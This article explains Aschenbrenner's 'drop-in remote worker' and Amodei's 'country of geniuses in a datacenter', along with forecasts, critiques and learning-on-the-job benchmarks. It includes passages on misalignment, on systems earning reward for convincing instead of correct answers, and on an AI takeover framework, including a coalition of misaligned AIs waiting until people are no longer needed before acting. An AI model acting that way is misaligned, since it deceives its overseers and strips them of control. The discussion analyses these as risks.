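# The "drop-in remote worker" and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in arguments about AI risk

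## The two essays and the ideas they assume

The "drop-in remote worker" and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" are two descriptions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from 2024. The first comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online in June. It means an AI system that a company could take on like a new employee and leave to finish weeks-long projects on a computer. The second comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October. It summarises what he calls "powerful AI", which is millions of fast copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Both men wrote as AI insiders and described the coming technology as a supply of labour.

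### The authors and their stakes

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on its Superalignment team, which sought ways to steer AI systems far smarter than any person. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that the company cited a leak of internal information. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign spies grossly inadequate. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. The Superalignment team dissolved within weeks of his firing, after both of its leaders left.

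Two months after the firing, Aschenbrenner published the essay and launched a hedge fund of the same name. He describes it on his website as an investment firm focused on AGI (artificial general intelligence, explained below), with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, among others. He wrote the essay for governments and investors, and its title reflects that change of audience. AI safety researchers normally use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which they regard as a possible danger, but Aschenbrenner used it for something he thought policymakers lacked. According to Goldman, some of those researchers thought he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch.

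Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Machines of Loving Grace* focuses on AI's benefits, but he says in it that he usually talks about the risks, because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas deliberate action can change the risks. He also worries that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists".

The two men's interests have since become linked. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that Aschenbrenner's fund grew to $45 billion, nearly failed in July 2026 when the bets it had made on AI hardware companies with borrowed money lost value, and survived with about $10 billion and its shares in Anthropic. He was about to marry Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, whom he had thanked in his essay. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*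 put the Anthropic stake at an estimated $5 billion, but gave a lower figure for the fund's earlier size, "more than $20bn". Each author therefore gains if investors believe that very capable AI is near. This is a reason to check their forecasts against evidence from other sources, but it doesn't make the forecasts false. The fund's losses in July aren't evidence against the forecasts either, since heavy borrowing can ruin an investor who is right about the technology.

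Aschenbrenner argues that if the trends behind recent progress continue, AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He thinks vast numbers of these systems working on AI would then produce superintelligence by the end of the decade. Because he expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, he wants AI laboratories secured against Chinese espionage and predicts that the US government will take charge of the work, much as it did with the atomic bomb.

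Amodei argues that, if everything goes right, powerful AI could defeat most diseases and help lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of its arrival. He expects progress to be fast but far from instant, because experiments take time, data is limited, and laws and habits change slowly however intelligent the AI is.

*Situational Awareness* makes a forecast and proposes a security programme, while *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about benefits. This difference comes more from the essays than from the images they use, since the country of geniuses can also illustrate a danger. Amodei's January 2026 sequel presents it as possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Fortune (2026) reported.

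### What the essays take for granted

Both essays assume something like today's large language models. A language model is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable numbers. During training, developers feed it text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Aschenbrenner cites a 2024 model that learned from over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows, and Aschenbrenner measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs". Each OOM is a factor of ten, so five make a factor of 100,000. He also counts better algorithms as extra "effective" compute, because they get the same result from less calculation.

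A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or a program score them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In the first chapter of his essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner notes that human raters liked a small model trained this way as much as a model more than 100 times larger without this training. His other example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. It first imitated expert games and then played millions of games against itself, and the second stage took it beyond human play. In 2024 he called developing an equivalent second stage for language models a key research problem. Developers have since made much progress on this in mathematics and programming, where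 a program can check the answer.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. In practice, the model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run some code. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. The drop-in remote worker and every AI in the country of geniuses are agents.

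AGI has no agreed definition. Aschenbrenner uses the term for AI that can do essentially all jobs that can be done remotely. Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Amodei's "powerful AI" fits neither definition exactly. A system could match ordinary office workers at every task, and so count as AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense, without outperforming any Nobel Prize winner.

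Misalignment means that a system's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. Reinforcement learning can cause this because it strengthens whatever scored well, which isn't always what the people doing the scoring wanted. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, they will reward both. As Goldman explains, the Superalignment team's problem was that this method depends on people judging the output, and they may lose that ability once systems understand more than they do. Loss of control is a more serious possibility, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future.

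### Risk arguments before 2024, and the remote-job yardstick

Earlier writing on AI risk often reasoned about one superintelligent machine. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose central worry is a system that becomes more capable than everyone else and imposes its goals. Readers had to accept many assumptions about such a machine before the argument could begin.

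A second tradition defined advanced AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts the term with "AGI" and "superintelligence", which refer to abilities. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation deciding what research to fund, and a definition based on effects suits a funder, who can stay neutral about how the technology will work. Ajeya Cotra, then at the same foundation, set out to estimate when transformative AI would arrive in a long draft report of 2020, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later summarised.

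Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most people who encountered its definition of "transformative AI" misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison to the industrial revolution sound routine. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, since it is hard to say what would count as a radical change in welfare or power. The paper also notes that Karnofsky's examples included AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, so a test based on jobs was already available within a definition based on effects.

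By November 2023 it had become a forecasting question. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue published that month, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch) each estimated when AI systems would be able to "replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". Oliver Habryka, who moderated, took the wording from one of Cotra's slide decks and treated it as one way to make transformative AI measurable.

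In this phrase, "current" limits the jobs to those that existed in 2023, so new occupations don't count. "Fully remote" excludes jobs that would require robots. "Able to" refers to what AI could do. A participant in the discussion under *AI Timelines* stressed that the jobs need only be automatable, and that employers might take years to automate them.

Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Using the same measure made it easier to see where they disagreed. Kokotajlo and Cotra both asked how much compute it would take and when developers would have it. They differed mostly over how much more compute and tinkering were needed. Erdil gave this way of forecasting about even odds of capturing what mattered. He said that if it failed, he saw no other clear path to AGI, which pushed his estimate out by decades. Cotra later wrote that her estimate had shortened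 substantially because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She added that she had overestimated how much use people other than programmers would get from it.

Kokotajlo's four years ended in 2027, the year Aschenbrenner would name seven months later. Their definitions are also close, though Aschenbrenner's AGI automates "all jobs that could be done remotely", while Kokotajlo's definition allowed an exception of one per cent. One critic of Kokotajlo's forecast had proposed a week-long software project as the sample task, because AI lacked the memory and the exploratory way of working to finish one. Aschenbrenner's remote worker does work that lasts weeks. There is no proof that he borrowed from the dialogue, though he and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the same time. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom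 inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well, and on this point at least that seems right. He described AI as a new colleague instead of a percentage of jobs automated.

### Why both authors wanted plain language

Amodei complains that the few people who discuss radical AI futures use an excessively "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes listeners take their claims less seriously. He thinks the tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, though he doesn't object that such technologies are impossible. He dislikes the term AGI for a similar reason, finding it imprecise and loaded with hype, and offers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. He also says that a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one, even if most of its details turn out wrong.

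Aschenbrenner keeps the term AGI but complains that others have watered it down to mean a really good chatbot. His test is whether a system could fully do his job or his friends' jobs. He too thinks it "important to be concrete". He writes that ideas he once held in the abstract had come to feel "extremely visceral", and that taking AGI by 2027 seriously requires "no esoteric beliefs, merely trend extrapolation of straight lines".

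That last claim holds for only part of his essay. Trend lines can support the view that models will keep improving, though he concedes that the trends might break, for instance if developers run out of training data. But they don't show that automated researchers would compress a decade of progress into a year, or that a government would take over the laboratories, so those claims need separate arguments. Amodei doesn't quite keep to his rule either, since he closes by discussing a novel by Iain M. Banks about a spacefaring civilisation whose values he admires.

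Plain language can also carry assumptions. Amodei writes that powerful AI would go off and do its tasks "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". Most readers know that a smart employee usually intends to do the job, so the comparison can lead them to assume the same of the AI.

### Capacity, disposition and opportunity

An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, could happen only if the systems had the capacity, the disposition and the opportunity to do it. The absence of any one of these would be enough to prevent it.

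Capacity is the ability to overpower human resistance. Skill at office work is evidence of capacity but is a different ability. Kokotajlo separated the two when a reader of *AI Timelines* questioned him. He expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote work before it could overpower humanity, because overpowering humanity would probably take a general-purpose agent capable of difficult original research. But he guessed that both abilities would arrive in the same year, possibly the same month. Someone who expects slower progress could accept his ordering and put many years between them.

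Disposition is the inclination to use that ability against people. A skilled worker may be loyal, indifferent or treacherous, and you can't tell which from a list of skills. Both authors address disposition separately from their images of the worker and the country. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to controlling superintelligence, which he calls an unsolved but solvable technical problem. Amodei writes that an aligned AI "would not want to" break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks", which his essay sets aside.

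Opportunity covers what the systems have access to, who is watching them, and whether anyone could still switch them off. It also affects when they might act. Kokotajlo thought that a coalition of misaligned systems would plausibly wait until it no longer needed people to keep the economy running. But employers decide much of the opportunity that systems get. A remote worker is of little use unless it can read the company's messages, change its code or spend its money, and each of these permissions also increases what a disloyal one could do.

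## What a drop-in remote worker is, and the argument that it would come by 2027

Near the end of his first chapter, Aschenbrenner describes the drop-in remote worker as an agent that joins a company and goes through onboarding like a new hire. It messages colleagues on the chat program Slack, uses the company's software and proposes code changes through pull requests. Given a big project, it can do "the model-equivalent of a human going away for weeks" and come back with the project finished. He later adds that it would plan, correct its own errors and know everything about its user and the company.

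"Weeks" refers to the amount of work in the project. A model writes faster than a person thinks, so it might finish a month's work in a day or two. "Drop-in" means the employer doesn't have to redesign the job. The AI gets the login, messages and manager a person would have had.

A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. Aschenbrenner compares the ChatGPT of 2024 to a person in an isolated box whom you can text. A tool such as a spreadsheet works only when someone operates it. A company can also automate individual tasks, but a person still has to decide which tasks need doing, carry material from one to the next and notice when a result is wrong. The drop-in remote worker would take over that coordination too.

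A drop-in remote worker also differs from AGI, which Aschenbrenner defines by the range of remote jobs it could do. An agent that could replace any bookkeeper but nobody else would be a drop-in remote worker but not AGI. A system that could do every remote job would be AGI, but it wouldn't be drop-in if each company first had to rebuild its procedures around it. Aschenbrenner doesn't maintain this distinction. He writes of dropping the workers in to automate all remote jobs at once, but elsewhere he requires only a system that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That second standard is much easier to meet, and it is enough for his later argument about superintelligence.

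### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner starts his forecast by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-2 (2019) could string together a few plausible sentences, and he likens it to a preschooler. GPT-4 (2023) scored better than most high-school students on standard exams, so he likens it to a smart high-schooler. He then asks how much more effective compute went into GPT-4 than into GPT-2, and whether the next four years would bring a similar increase.

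Using Epoch AI's estimates, he puts GPT-4's training compute at 3,000 to 10,000 times GPT-2's, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude more. He estimates that better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. He thinks compute will very likely grow by 2 more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, using clusters of chips that cost tens of billions of dollars. He considers 3 plausible, using clusters that cost over $100 billion.

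| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The best guess of 5 OOMs depends on the higher figure for compute. The long-run trends he cites are half an OOM a year for compute and the same for algorithms, which add up to 4 OOMs over four years. Falling one OOM short wouldn't defeat the argument, but the trend lines alone give a smaller jump than the previous one.

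The evidence for the next step, from effective compute to ability, is mixed. Models' errors in predicting text have fallen steadily over about 15 OOMs of effective compute, and OpenAI found a similar trend on coding problems over 6. But nobody measures models in school years. Aschenbrenner calls that comparison "highly imperfect" but still uses it to conclude that a second jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field.

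### Unhobbling

Even if he is right about that, the result could be an expert chatbot. The other half of the argument is unhobbling, Aschenbrenner's word for removing limits that keep a model from applying abilities it already has. If you had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind, you would do badly, and until about 2022 people used language models this way. Letting a model write out its reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought, improved results on such problems as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

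He also cites results from agents. On SWE-Bench, a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14–23% inside Devin, an early coding agent whose software organises the model's work into steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used further training, tools and similar software to raise one underlying GPT-4 model's score on METR's agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

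Aschenbrenner leaves these gains out of his count of orders of magnitude because he can't put them on the same scale. His argument therefore has the fewest numbers for the step from chatbot to worker. In 2024 he thought three improvements would be enough for that step, perhaps with a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4.

One was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read the company's documents, seen its message history or talked to the team. He expected long context to help. Context, the text a model can take into account at one time, had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Google's researchers put a dictionary and grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context, the model learned to translate the language about as well as a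 person using the same materials.

Another was using a computer the way an employee does, with video calls, email, shared documents and ordinary applications. Aschenbrenner thought this was the simplest of the three, because models were already learning to process images as well as text.

The remaining improvement was to have models think for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it went off course or got stuck. To show how much room for improvement there was, he converted tokens into working time, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. That is 6,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 in a 40-hour week, so a three-week project takes about 720,000 tokens, and a million tokens is just over four weeks' work. He rounded his equivalents, and the last column below gives the exact ranges.

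| Tokens of reasoning | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | At 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 1 to 10 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 1 hour 40 minutes to 2 working days |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 2 working days to 4 weeks |
| Millions | Several months | 4 weeks to 10 months |

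Moving from the first row to the last takes 4 OOMs more computation while the model is working. Aschenbrenner estimates the possible effect using a result from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of extra training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs of extra computation while working would replace roughly 3 OOMs of training, or about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

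The table converts amounts of text into working time, regardless of the quality of the thinking. Extra tokens are useful only if the model stays on course. Aschenbrenner recognized this, and noted that the internet contains hardly any records of someone's complete thoughts over a month-long project, so models couldn't learn to stay on course by imitation. He guessed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and to catch their own mistakes. But rewarding success on long projects can also shape a model's aims in ways its developers don't intend.

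### How sure Aschenbrenner was

At his most confident, he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". At the start of the same chapter he calls it only "strikingly plausible", and near the end he concedes that "the error bars are large".

He considers a shortage of training data the most serious risk to his forecast. Without duplicates, a widely used copy of the public web holds about 30 trillion tokens, and one 2024 model had already trained on half that number. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but after about 16 passes, more repetition doesn't help. He sees "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter as much as the internet did without ever becoming AGI. Unhobbling might also fall short, leaving expert chatbots that can't do a colleague's job. But a breakthrough in long reasoning might bring AGI before 2027.

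An addendum to the chapter explains why he concentrates so much probability on this decade. He is unsure how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, but he thinks the world will gain about ten in the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 a decade when ordinary computer chips were improving fastest. This pace can't continue, because a trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most that anyone could pay for, and designers can specialise chips for AI only once. If the present expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, AGI might be a long way off.

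He concludes that the "modal" year for AGI, the single most likely one, should fall later this decade. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because someone could agree with him about the most likely year and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2040. He allows that reasonable people can disagree about the median.

### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner predicted that AI's economic value would jump when the drop-in worker arrived. Models better than GPT-4 but short of a drop-in worker would be useful only after a lot of what he calls "schlep", the tedious work of changing procedures and building software around them. If models improved faster than companies could do this work, the drop-in worker would arrive while most companies were still getting little from earlier models. Because it would need hardly any integration, its economic value would appear abruptly. In the online chapter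 of Situational Awareness he writes that he expects this effect, while in the PDF edition he writes only that it might happen.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, accepts part of this argument. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that AI workers with human abilities would spread through companies very quickly. They could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and hiring them would be less risky because an employer could copy a worker it had already vetted. He concludes that existing models must lack abilities that workers have, since AI companies were earning a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers are paid. He calls the excuse that new technology always spreads slowly "cope".

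Patel put this to Amodei in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that adoption was slow even for products that worked. He said a single developer could set up Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in almost no time. At a large company, lawyers and security staff had to approve it first, and then leaders had to explain the purchase to the managers below them and plan how 3,000 developers would start using it. He expected even far more capable AI to spread "fast, but not infinitely fast".

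Aschenbrenner and Amodei are partly talking about different purchases. A company that hires a person already has a contract, a probation period and a supervisor ready, and can rely on the law if the new employee steals. Amodei's customers were buying software that takes actions, and few of them had procedures for that. A true drop-in worker would remove the need to redesign the work, but the company would still have to decide which accounts and secrets to trust it with. The boom is therefore more plausible for a software team that already works with agents than for a hospital or a bank. Aschenbrenner makes a similar exception for medicine and law, where he thinks regulation could slow adoption.

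### Cases the definition doesn't settle

A system might do every task in an insurance assessor's job on the day it arrives but never get better at it. Aschenbrenner's comparison with a new hire suggests that this system wouldn't qualify as a drop-in remote worker, because a person who is little use after five minutes is "quite useful a month in", and onboarding has to supply what the person learns in that month. A system that can learn this by reading qualifies for as long as everything relevant fits in its context, but one that starts each day with the same manual and retains none of the previous day's corrections doesn't, even if it gets a perfect score on a list of the job's tasks.

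A different system might do the whole job, but only after the company has reorganised around it. That system isn't drop-in, and Aschenbrenner would presumably class it with the intermediate models that need schlep. It could still replace just as many people, though the effects would come as companies reorganised instead of in a sudden boom. Someone counting the jobs replaced could therefore call it a drop-in remote worker even though it doesn't meet the definition.

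The hardest case to classify is a system that does nine-tenths of a job superbly and the rest unreliably. Much depends on whether it can recognize the part it does unreliably. If it can, and stops to ask for help, a manager can treat it like a talented junior employee. But if its mistakes look exactly like its successes, somebody has to check everything, and it no longer works independently. Unnoticed errors are a bigger problem on long projects. A worker that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices an error, will complete 100 dependent steps correctly only about 37% of the time. Catching errors along the way raises that figure enormously, which is why error correction matters so much to the argument about longer thinking. Aschenbrenner gives no threshold for reliability, but the fair comparison seems to be a competent employee, who also makes mistakes.

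### Kannegieter's four leaps of faith

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published by the national-security site Lawfare two months after the essay, argues that the forecast rests on four "leaps of faith". Reliability is among Kannegieter's main complaints.

He begins with the comparison between GPT-4 and a smart high-schooler. GPT-4 did better than most teenagers in exams, but a teenager can learn to drive and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. If the two kinds of intelligence don't belong on one scale, you can't expect another advance of the same size to produce an expert. This criticism still holds, and it applies to remote work because employers pay for the whole job, including the parts that exams don't test.

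He next claimed that language models can't reason. He cited GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic, which never rose above 10% once the numbers reached five digits, and a set of abstract puzzles on which the best system scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Later evidence has gone against this claim. In June 2025 Patel, who doubted that AI would replace white-collar workers soon, looked at the steps two newer models took to solve problems and wrote, "It's actually reasoning!" Aschenbrenner's guess that reinforcement learning would teach models to think at length was much closer to the truth.

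Kannegieter adds to the familiar worry about running out of training text by noting that much expertise has never been written down and that some experts couldn't explain what they do. He also points out that AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, whereas most office work has no such score. Amodei had a much smaller version of this doubt in 2026. He was nearly certain that AI would master work that a program can check, but had "a little bit of uncertainty" about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He added that skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to other tasks.

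The last leap is the assumption that researchers will solve hallucination, the production of false statements that look true. Kannegieter notes that the word appears once in 165 pages. An AI that does research would soon be useless if it sometimes fabricated a result and then built on it. He doesn't think unhobbling helps, because giving a model a web browser doesn't teach it which pages are reliable.

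He grants that none of these problems is inherently unsolvable. He objects to the date, and to a style of writing that states the conclusion boldly and puts the doubts elsewhere. He notes that AGI a decade later than 2027 would still be much earlier than the average forecast in a survey of AI researchers, which gave a 50% chance of automating work like theirs by 2060.

### Learning on the job

Patel's objection is narrower and has held up better. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his programme, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to publish. He rated them five out of ten, and it bothered him that they did not improve. His human editors had improved over months by noticing small things about his taste and his audience, and he had no way to give a model that kind of feedback.

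Patel compares rewriting a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, because a child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Models do learn within a session, but they lose what they learned when it ends. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because systems that can't build up experience can't work as employees.

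Aschenbrenner had seen part of this problem. In a note on training data, he wrote that people turn what they have just learned into lasting skill through practice, and that developers had no similar way to move what a model learns in its context into the model itself. He didn't connect this with onboarding, where he expected long context to be enough.

Amodei defended that expectation to Patel. He said that a million tokens of context can hold days or weeks of human learning, and that broad training plus long context might be enough for very powerful AI. He said customers rarely complained that Claude Code hadn't spent a year at their company, because it could read the code. Patel answered that programming is unusual, since a project's code is a written record of most of what an engineer needs to know. Few other jobs leave such a record. At Aschenbrenner's conversion rate, six months of an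 editor's thoughts would come to about 6 million tokens, several times the million Amodei described, even without counting what the editor saw and heard. Amodei said longer contexts were an engineering problem, and he saw a good chance of true learning on the job within a year or two.

Researchers have since tried to measure the ability. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems sequences of related problems with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and halfway through the labels change. The researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once with a fresh start for every problem, and calculated

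gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with memory, so one that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from a system that kept the whole history in its context. The same model scored 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes, and some elaborate memory software did worse. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong. Amodei's bet on long context therefore looks better than the alternatives so far, but it achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

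*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. It has 120 series of five linked assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of all the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. A round of feedback and one revision raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These figures reflect ability as well as learning, since a system that can't do the first assignment never reaches the other four. Developers have also released stronger models than the ones in either test. Even so, a manager would expect a new employee to improve more after feedback.

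Two replies to Patel dispute how much the missing ability matters. In a comment below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He adds that on many valuable tasks, including programming, models in 2025 failed for other reasons, such as getting confused. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that progress also accumulates in another way, because once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again.

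Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he wrote that learning at a human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

### Whether a job is a bundle of tasks

Mowshowitz's reply works best if the same tasks keep coming back, which Patel doubts. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025, he recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, she will face some other small puzzle next week,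 and nobody will build a training programme for each. He argues that people are valuable because they don't need such programmes, and that you can't automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills.

Amodei agrees that automating tasks is different from eliminating jobs, at least in programming. He told Patel that people had misread his prediction that AI would write 90% of code as a prediction that 90% of programmers would be out of work. Several stages lie between the two, in which AI writes all the code, then does most of the surrounding work such as testing, and then does everything that programmers do today. Even at that last stage, he said, engineers could move on to managing the AI, though he expected demand for them to fall by 90% eventually.

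Aschenbrenner answers the objection by arguing that AI needs to automate only one job first, that of an AI researcher. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of questions, runs experiments and interprets the results, all on a computer. If AI can do that, Aschenbrenner argues, automated researchers will remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else, which would include the problem of learning on the job. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly replied to Patel that an advance that seems likely to come in 2032 could come in 2028 if AI is doing the research by then.

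Patel finds this "super implausible". The automated researchers would have to work out how to make AI learn from experience, which people have failed to do for decades, even though they would lack a learning ability that children have. But a researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it, and AI research leaves the kind of written, checkable record that has made programming easier to automate than most work. Greenblatt guesses that AI will fully automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

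## What a country of geniuses in a datacenter is, and how many workers it would hold

Aschenbrenner starts with one new employee and multiplies later, whereas Amodei starts with the whole population. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" summarises six properties that together define powerful AI. Amodei expects such a system to resemble today's language models, though it might combine several models or need a different kind of training. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. It would have these properties:

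1. Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. Interfaces: it has everything a person working virtually has, from video and a keyboard to internet access. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does all this more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
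3. Autonomy: it can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
4. No body: it exists only on computers, but through them it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
5. Copies and speed: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed, unless it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software.
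6. Cooperation: the copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as people would, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

The autonomy property is almost the same as Aschenbrenner's description of the remote worker. The interface property is hard to meet, because a system that was brilliant at proving theorems but bad at using a spreadsheet would fail it. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, and he explicitly includes creativity. He based the speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. He thought the slowdown from larger models and the speedup from better chips had roughly cancelled out.

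### What readers may add to the phrase

"Geniuses" describes the quality of the work, but the word understates its breadth. Most human geniuses excel in one or two fields, while Amodei's system has to excel in most. None of the six properties requires the independent mind that people also associate with genius, which is stubborn, curious and chooses its own problems. A system that had no desires of its own and solved whatever problems its owner gave it could meet all six.

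"Country" describes the number of copies and their ability to coordinate. Unlike the people of a real country, who have different upbringings and opinions, copies of one model start out identical, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge and may all make the same mistake. Amodei requires only that the copies can cooperate if needed, not that they have a government or national interests. In ordinary commercial use, they would work for many customers at once, and two copies might prepare opposite sides of the same lawsuit. Yet in the sentence after he introduces the phrase, Amodei calls the whole population "such an entity", as if it were a single actor.

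Amodei was more careful in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he asks readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He warns that the analogy "is not perfect", because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. He adds that nearly all AI systems may derive from a very small number of base models.

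"Datacenter" describes where the copies are and reminds readers that they have no bodies. It also makes people picture one building, though the copies could be spread across many. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from other companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even a single machine can be spread out. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, describes a Google network that lets customers join a million AI chips at several sites into one supercomputer. Switching off the country could therefore mean dealing with several owners in many places. But each site has an owner and an electricity supply, and the copies can't keep the owner out the way a real country can close its borders.

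### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what this population could do. In one, superior intelligence builds on itself and solves every scientific and practical problem within days. In the other, progress depends so much on data and social factors that more intelligence would add very little. He attributes this second worry to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

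Amodei's own approach comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Economists call the benefit of one more pilot the marginal return to labour. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. To answer this, he lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve.

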